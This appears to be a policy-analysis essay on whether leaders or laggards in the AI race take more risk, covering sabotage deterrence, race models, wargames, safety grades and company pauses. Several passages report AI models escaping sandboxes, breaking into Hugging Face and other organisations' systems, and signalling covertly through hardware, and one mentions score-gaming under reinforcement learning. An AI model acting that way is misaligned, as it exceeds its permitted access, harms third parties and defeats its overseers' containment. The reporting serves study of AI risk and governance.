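*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programmes as precedents for sabotage. Both programmes recovered, so neither precedent is very encouraging for a saboteur. But a delay could matter more in AI. If China is about six and a half months behind, setting the leading American companies back by a year would put it in front. China would have to disrupt several companies, because stopping only one would leave the others ahead.

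The opportunity for sabotage might also disappear, because a leader can spread its work over more sites and protect them better, and its own AI might find the weaknesses in its systems before an attacker does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if sabotage stopped working, MAIM would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A laggard that expected to lose the option of sabotage would have a reason to use it sooner.

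One proposal, which Mueller traces to *Superintelligence Strategy*, is for the United States to reassure its rivals by deliberately leaving its AI infrastructure vulnerable. He warns that a country cannot maximise both protection and reassurance, because a data centre that China could easily disrupt might also be exposed to terrorists and thieves.

#### Whether threats would escalate

Possible attacks range from interfering with software to destroying data centres. Mueller notes that covert attacks are hard to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish, though an attack small enough to hide may do less damage. A large attack could lead to war because the victim would probably know who was behind it.

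Retaliation in kind is a poor deterrent against a laggard, because if each side wrecks the other's AI projects, the leader loses more. Mueller compares the laggard to a chess player who gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen. To deter the attack, the leader may have to threaten something much worse than damage to the laggard's AI, and the laggard may not believe the threat. Being behind could make a state more willing to attack because it has less AI of its own to lose.

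Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that they are describing incentives and capabilities that states already have, not advocating attacks. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that a carefully maintained system could discourage dangerous projects and prevent escalation, much as the mutual threat of nuclear force might. However, a leader has more reason to test the threat under MAIM than a superpower has under nuclear deterrence. The superpower could comply by not attacking, but the leader has to stop research that it wants to do and may consider peaceful.

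### Why the case for racing also implies a risk of war

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American race to superintelligence would be self-defeating, partly because it risks war. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, China has a strong reason to stop the United States before it succeeds, by force if necessary. The paper also argues that a race would make loss of control more likely and would undermine liberal democracy.

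Influential people have made the case that they criticise. According to *Against racing to AGI*, Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. (Amodei's call for slower progress came later.)

Katzke and Futerman give a good reason to expect more danger of war as the advantage from winning the race grows. Supporters of racing can worry less about war if they agree with Fearon that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence, but then they also have less reason to race. If they think AGI would be decisive, they have to explain why China would let the United States get it first. They could answer that China might not notice in time or might lack the means to stop the project. Racing might also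 be the lesser evil if China would race whatever the United States did. Whether the danger of war is worse than losing the race depends on how likely China is to attack and how likely it is to win.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an American project have detailed plans for a nuclear-armed rival that threatens military action, possibly including nuclear strikes, because it believes the project is close to a decisive advantage. The plans would be as detailed as the plan for nuclear war that the United States maintained from 1961 to 2003. The paper also proposes that if the project paused because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the government would tell China, ideally show it evidence of the danger, and begin work on a treaty.

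### Reassuring the state that is behind

A leader could try to remove the laggard's motive for attacking. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They mention that fear of trampling could also lead foreign governments to develop AI more recklessly to keep up. Reassurance might therefore reduce corner-cutting as well as the danger of war.

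Rivals could hold off from attacking even if they didn't feel completely safe. They might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one against them. The laggard from the previous section would get 0.32 a year by fighting now and 0.24 by waiting, but the 0.24 assumes that all three are true. If any of them is false, the balance of power stays as it is and waiting brings 0.52 a year. The laggard should therefore attack only if it thinks the chance that all three are true is above 71%.

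| Chance the laggard gives each fear | Chance that all three come true | Yearly income if it waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.24 | Attack |
| 90% | 73% | 0.316 | Attack |
| 80% | 51% | 0.377 | Wait |

(Each chance assumes that the fears before it have come true.) Small doubts add up quickly, so the leader may need to change its rival's mind only a little. This holds for a state that cares about the average result, but one that put its own survival above everything else might attack at much lower odds.

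The promise is hard to make believable. A damaged reputation hurts a country that depends on others, but it might seem trivial to one with overwhelming power. Leaders can also be replaced or change their minds once domination becomes possible. Patell and Guest therefore look for steps that would make trampling difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted to do it, but many of these depend on technology that does not yet exist.

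Private ownership of the leading model may not reassure a rival government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, to the wider power of the American state. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote in 2025 that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them, but Patell and Guest think this overlooks the possibility of building trust by showing restraint. Mazarr, too, would replace the threats of MAIM with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

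*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop defences against whatever military uses of AI its rivals come up with. The aim is to avoid disaster whichever country is ahead, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. In terms of Powell's model, good defences would reduce the shift in power caused by losing the race, so a United States that fell behind would have less reason to panic.

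This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. It might also do little to ease China's fears, since a well-protected American project would be harder for China to stop. Rideout's advantage over MAIM is that it would still be useful if deterrence failed.

### Games of racing and sabotage

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models when two countries would speed up at the expense of safety, leaving out attacks. Each country chooses a baseline or accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Both lose c if either accelerates, because a disaster would hurt everyone.

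A country that accelerates while its rival does not gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

If the rival is already accelerating, the country pays c whatever it does, so it always accelerates too. The table shows each country's expected payoff for A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. (These values are invented, and make the gain from better odds 16.)

| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
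| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for it, 34 for its rival | 46 for it, 14 for its rival |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When the cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of the 60 each would get if neither did. When the cost is 30, each country accelerates only if it expects the other to, so trust and a way to check on each other are enough to keep both careful.

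Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The countries can then agree to be careful, and each can threaten to accelerate for good if the other breaks the agreement. In their equations, if being careful and accelerating earn the same before AGI arrives, this threat keeps both countries careful in the first column as long as AGI has less than a 62.5% chance of arriving in any one round. Above that, a country that cheated would probably win before its rival could respond. A round is roughly the time it takes to discover cheating, so faster detection makes an agreement easier to keep, as it did in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

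The two countries in the model are identical, so it cannot show how a laggard would differ from a leader. Abraham and colleagues note that countries might have different payoffs, and that coming second might even be an advantage. They cite evidence that China may be more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in building the most advanced models. As the payoff for coming second approaches the payoff for coming first, the reason to accelerate disappears. A state that expected to do well as a follower would have little reason to take risks, however far behind it was.

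*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China, with sabotage as one of the available policies. The two countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but in the single-round version the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Competition gets worse when Root adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse and loss of control.

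Root's result counts against MAIM, whose supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will usually be enough of a deterrent. In Root's equilibrium, both states sabotage each other as a matter of policy. Repetition made cooperation easier to sustain in one of the two RAND models and increased competition in the other. This difference probably comes from the payoffs each model assumes, which nobody has measured for real governments.

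### Crisis exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's Day After AGI exercises, in which participants discuss how to respond to an imaginary crisis in American national or economic security, while someone plays the national security adviser. In a scenario called Two Moonshots, players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that such a belief raises the danger of attack. But nobody assigned the players their beliefs, and people who favour aggressive policies may also be more inclined to believe that a race has a single winner.

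Girven reports that RAND's team ran 52 two-hour sessions over about a year, using nine scenarios. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which implies roughly 13 players per session. With only about six sessions per scenario on average, one forceful participant could easily affect the result. Players may also be more willing to recommend an attack than real officials, who would have to face the consequences.

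An article in the military affairs publication War on the Rocks argues that much of a wargame's value lies in showing how and why players reach their decisions, especially if they play it only once or twice. On this view, a wargame can reveal an argument that officials might find persuasive in a crisis, or an option that nobody had planned for, but it is a poor way to estimate the chance of an attack. To find out whether falling behind changes decisions, researchers could run the same crisis many times and randomly assign the players' country to be ahead or behind.

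Language models could make this affordable, but War on the Rocks warns that their answers depend on the prompt's wording, as they did in the AI race experiment, and that their stated reasoning can be false.

Experts also disagree about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors, who think it likely, at one extreme and Burdette and his colleagues at the other. More exercises are unlikely to settle this, because much of the dispute is about what AGI will be able to do and what Chinese and American leaders will believe about it.

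## How AI companies have behaved when ahead and when behind

AI companies live with the results of their decisions, unlike the players in a crisis exercise. But they are hard to compare because only a few are near the frontier, they differ in many ways besides their position in the race, and they do much of their work in secret.

### Safety grades and position in the race

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, used published documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Seven experts graded the companies in each area, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. One of the experts, Robert Trager, co-wrote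 several of the race models described earlier.

| Company | Score (A = 4, F = 0) | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | No |
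| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not rated | F | No |

The three companies at the frontier have the three best scores, averaging 2.3 compared with 0.75 for the other six. But none of them does well on existential safety (which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control), where the best grade is D+.

Some of the difference in scores reflects openness. The five companies that answered the questionnaire are also the five highest scorers. Answering counts as one of the indicators and gives the experts evidence they would otherwise lack, so a follower that was careful but secretive would score badly.

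Tracking companies over time is a better test because it compares each one with itself, as the weightlifting study did with athletes. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both were behind the frontier companies, so being behind cannot by itself explain why they moved in opposite directions. Anthropic had the highest grade in the first edition, in November 2024, when OpenAI was a much larger business. Small changes in grade mean little, however, because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to the latest edition.

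### Other reasons why leaders might score higher

Being able to afford more testing does not guarantee a company a high score. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, and its score is half of Anthropic's. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars that a cutting-edge model now costs. Meta and xAI are both among them, yet xAI got an F.

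The attitudes of founders and managers probably matter more than a company's position in the race. Amodei recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he worked on the risks of AI as early as 2016, long before Anthropic existed. A company with such a founder might be fairly careful in any position. Mistral is at the other end of the table, and the experts found that its leaders consistently play down the risks of the most advanced AI.

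Regulation pushes companies to produce the same paperwork whether they are ahead or behind. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The experts attributed Z.ai's grade largely to Chinese regulation, but Mistral, which is based in the European Union, came last.

Leaders may also take more precautions because their models are more dangerous. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote working exploits for them, so the company had a strong reason to restrict it. A developer whose model cannot do this does not have the same reason to restrict it.

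There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because safety work takes time. Careless companies should tend to move ahead of careful ones, as bold players did in the AI race experiment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security caused OpenAI significant costs and delays, and that new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If this bias were the main influence on the grades, the leaders would have the worst ones, but they don't. Either safety work slows companies too little to change their order in the race, or the frontier companies have other advantages that make up for the lost time.

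### What safety frameworks allow when a rival is less careful

A safety framework sets out what a company will do if its models become dangerously capable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one with two thresholds. Models with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing them. Models with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing them.

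The framework makes an exception for the behaviour of rivals. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements under four conditions:

- it has rigorously confirmed that the danger has changed;
- it judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
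- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, drawing on a Fortune report, called OpenAI's possible release of a critical-risk model a major change, because the company's previous policy ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

OpenAI could use this exception whether it was ahead or behind, but a company that is behind will meet the condition more often, because its rivals release dangerous models first. The exception resembles the copying rule in the model by Han and colleagues, but it limits how far the copier can lower its safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 90 out of 100 and a careless rival's rated 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 but no lower. If every other company had the same exception, they could all drop to just above 40, and the least careful developer would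 in effect set the standard for the industry.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. If the careless rival's release creates a 10% risk of disaster, five more companies could each add one percentage point and call their own increase small, but together they would raise the risk to 15%. OpenAI may change these rules. In August 2026 it acknowledged that its framework was out of date, and it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

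Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. In version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to stop regardless of what others do. It promises to delay development if it is leading the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody.

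If Anthropic fell behind, this policy would release it from its promise to delay. It is also unclear whether the promise would hold in a close race, because a company can honestly doubt that it is the leader. The Index recommends that Anthropic restore its earlier commitment.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. Three of the four companies were at the frontier, so being ahead did not make them keep their pledges. But this comparison is unfair to leaders, because companies that never made a pledge had none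 to weaken.

### Companies that fell behind

Google is the clearest case of a company that accepted more risk after a rival overtook it. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had developed capable chatbots but was reluctant to release them, partly because their mistakes could damage its reputation. In January 2023, The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI and to speed up its fairness and ethics reviews of new technology.

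Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February. Bloomberg reported in April that some employees who tested it had urged the company not to launch it, and that one had called Bard a pathological liar. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its AI principles.

This is good evidence that falling behind can lower a company's standards for releasing a product. But the dangers were mostly false statements and bad advice, and a company that accepts these might still refuse to risk a catastrophe. The public had also tolerated ChatGPT's errors, so Google would have had less reason to worry about its reputation even if it had not felt threatened.

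xAI's record is harder to interpret. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. It published a card the following month. The omission looks like a laggard's haste, but Grok 4 was at the top of the Artificial Analysis index when it came out, so xAI had briefly reached the front by that measure. A year later the Index experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure that connected dangerous test results to decisions about release.

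Leading companies had also released models without safety reports that spring. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the best models in the world, about three weeks before publishing its model card, saying the release was experimental. OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Late or missing safety reports were therefore common among companies both ahead and behind.

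While it was behind, Meta became more cautious in some ways and less cautious in others. It had long released its models' weights for anyone to download, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it would have to be careful about what it released in this way, and its Muse Spark model of April 2026 was closed. Meta may have done this for safety, but keeping a model closed also stops competitors from using it. Meta also published a more detailed safety framework, with provisions on loss of control, which helped to raise its grade. In the same period, it weakened its pledge to pause.

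### Accidents and pauses at the leading companies

The Index stopped collecting evidence just before a run of serious accidents, many of them at the companies it graded highest. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a group of models without their usual guardrails. The models escaped from their sandbox through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta has also disclosed an incident.

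These failures show that leading companies can be careless or overconfident, but not that they are more careless than followers. A more capable model is better at escaping, so the same precautions will fail more often at leading companies. Leading weightlifters also failed more often than those behind them, even though they attempted less risky lifts. Companies that share more information may also be more likely to report an escape, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company that reports no accidents has had none or has not disclosed them.

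The leaders also slowed down several times in 2026.

| Period | Company | What it delayed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Its ability to attack software |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest training run for longer | The Hugging Face attack and signs that its Astra model might have Critical hacking ability |
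| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model found a way out of its closed environment |
| From 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The risk of unauthorised behaviour |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of training for its next flagship model | A need for better security and alignment |

OpenAI had already cut its frontier models off from the live internet and built them an offline copy of the web to practise on. On 20 September a model got out through a mistake in the system that looks up internet addresses. During the pause, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), teams of AI agents hunted for weaknesses and found no easy route to the internet that monitors would miss. But they did find previously unknown software flaws, escapes from the virtual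 machines meant to contain them, and a way for agents to signal to each other through the hardware.

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that agents had found flaws in almost every service that OpenAI had left connected after the Hugging Face attack, and that these flaws gave limited internet access. A longer pause in August might have prevented September's escape. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, and that its new requirements slow its releases.

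OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. The company's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

All these delays came from leading companies, but OpenAI's pauses followed accidents that might have made a company that was behind pause too. The company was also short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company may give up less by pausing training when it can use the same chips to serve waiting customers, though nobody has shown that this influenced OpenAI's decision.

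Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of caution by a leader, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company put off training by at least six weeks and may extend the delay in January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards, in addition to dozens of engineers who had already left capabilities work. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

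Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, reports that only a few months often separate the main American developers, while Anthropic puts its lead over the big Chinese companies at 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay could therefore use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of Anthropic's lead over the Chinese companies.

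Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay because nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. In October, the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents. It said the delay was to protect against theft, and warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products. A false statement in the listing documents would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The same article quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. If he is right, the leader knowingly let its rivals get closer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader would do this only if it had lead to spare.

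### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, two days before OpenAI resumed training, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
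- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. It specifies no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard points out, so one company's audit could be far stricter than another's.

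Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the accord, and so did Meta and xAI, which were behind them. This provides little evidence about how a company's position in the race affects its caution, because the accord sets no limit on speed, so a company that was behind could sign without giving up its chance to catch up. The lack of a limit is also why the accord slows nobody in Gan's model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing, according to the Hindustan Times, but nothing suggests that they objected to the terms.

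The accord might still help firms hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can do so only if they find out soon enough when a rival speeds up. Outside auditors could provide that information if they used comparable tests and shared the results with other companies, but the accord requires neither.

### Proposals for agreed limits

In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going past each limit, which would affect their speed. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Shared standards would remove part of that disadvantage.

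Their preferred metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On a collection of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once it reached about 0.76, although the improvement from 0.99 looks small. Assuming natural logarithms, a model at 0.99 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a model at 0.76 as someone choosing among 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

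He suggests that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Today's method of reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable, so one possible milestone is a replacement for it.

A common limit on AI capabilities would stop the leader first, and followers could catch up while it waited. The gap also closes this way in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, which a leader may refuse if the follower is too far behind. Raising the limit could create a new problem, because the companies might then be level, and level competitors tried hardest in Kassab and Xie's patent race experiment.

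Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that this one has serious drawbacks as a limit. It describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his article, includes his comparison of OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI.

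| Model | Pretraining loss (log-perplexity) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects developers to find ways to game the number, and to rely more on reinforcement learning if it is the only stage without a limit. Badly designed reinforcement learning can teach a model to aim for high scores instead of doing what people want. He would combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and external auditors working inside each company.

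Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, so the two men disagree mainly about how much this matters. The table supports Kaplan's objection to using perplexity alone, but it is a weaker argument against OpenAI's proposal, which would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Each measure could also favour some companies over others. A limit on pretraining would constrain a company less if more of its progress came from reinforcement learning, and companies have reason to prefer the measure that constrains them least.

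Anthropic also wants a waiting period between finishing a frontier model and using it to build a better one, because AI now does much of this work. Claude led 26% of the process of building a new model by August 2026, up from about zero at the start of the year, an Anthropic official said in Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days on its own and wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90. The wait it proposes is four to six times as long when its rivals would have to wait too, which gives a rough idea of how much competition limits a leader's caution. However, Anthropic may have chosen 14 days simply because it regards the rule as an experiment. The rule exempts work on alignment and security, and Anthropic decides what counts as such work.

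### Whether leaders ask for restraint more often

The most detailed proposals for slowing down have come from two companies at the frontier, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. Companies behind the frontier have shown some support too. Musk backed Amodei's call, and Microsoft, whose models trail the best, quickly followed OpenAI in publishing its perplexity. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, about level with the base model of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's disclosure is only mild evidence of restraint, because a follower gives up much less by publishing a number than by stopping.

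Leading companies have several reasons to be the first to call for restrictions. They see the most capable models before anyone else, and their own models caused many of the accidents. They may also want to protect their lead, but that motive would better explain support for a freeze that keeps everyone in place than for a limit on capability or a wait after each frontier model, which would hold back the leaders while others caught up. Heavy auditing rules might be easier for a large company to afford, though.

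The leading companies' offers also changed during the year. In July the Future of Life Institute observed that every company's call for a pause depended on several well-resourced rivals, including some in China, stopping at the same time on terms that all could verify. None would go first, but within weeks OpenAI had paused some of its training alone, and Anthropic followed with its own delay in the autumn. OpenAI was already a leader when it made the conditional offer, so a model's escape seems to have done more to change its behaviour than its position in the race did.

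These delays lasted weeks, and neither company has offered to give up its lead entirely. Anthropic wrote in its listing documents that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Amodei rejects a full stop because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because this is far longer than the American lead over China, he thinks it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

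## How the United States and China have behaved in the AI race

Governments can interfere with a rival's progress in ways that companies can't. The United States has tried to keep its lead by denying China the best chips, and American officials accuse Chinese companies of smuggling those chips and copying American models. The AI race may not explain this behavior, even though it fits a leader and a laggard, because both countries did similar things before the race began. Chinese companies also do not always want what their government wants.

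### American chip controls

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies.

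This is a peaceful way to stop a rival from becoming stronger, much like General Groves's secret purchases of uranium in the 1940s. In theory it could also make the race safer, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes more care when its lead is larger. So far the American government has not used its lead to make the race safer, since Trump has rejected a slowdown.

The controls have loosened at times as well as tightened. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to most of the world and covered the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. Nvidia objected that the rule would squander America's advantage, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule. In December 2025 Trump said he would let China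 buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, if the US government received a 25% fee, according to JD Supra.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this decision into effect, with the stated aim of American technological superiority. An exporter may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers. China could therefore get no more than a third of the two countries' combined supply of that chip, and American companies would also have newer chips. An official at the bureau also argued that the sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

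In November 2026 the administration closed a gap in the controls that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

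| How a Chinese company might get computing power | American rule at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Importing chips better than the H200 | The bureau normally refuses a licence |
| Importing H200s or their equivalents | Case-by-case review, with a cap on volume |
| Renting more than about 750 H100s abroad | The data centre's supplier needs a licence, reviewed case by case |
| Buying through Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil | Shipments need a licence, with an exception for American companies |

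Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content to customers. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters.

Commercial interests and diplomacy probably explain more of these reversals than the size of the American lead, which does not explain them very well. Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about delays at the Commerce Department, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Days earlier, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.

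Trump has also suggested selling Nvidia's current Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they will no longer be the most advanced. This resembles the bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, except that China has not offered to stop its own research in return.

### What American courts have established about theft and smuggling

The clearest case of stolen AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets by a federal jury in San Francisco in January 2026. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, so the verdict doesn't show that any Chinese official asked him to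 do it.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling offences in October 2025. Hsu and others had used false paperwork to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The Justice Department announced the pleas on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump said he would allow H200 sales. Hsu's motive was presumably profit, and one case cannot show how much of China's computing power comes from smuggled chips.

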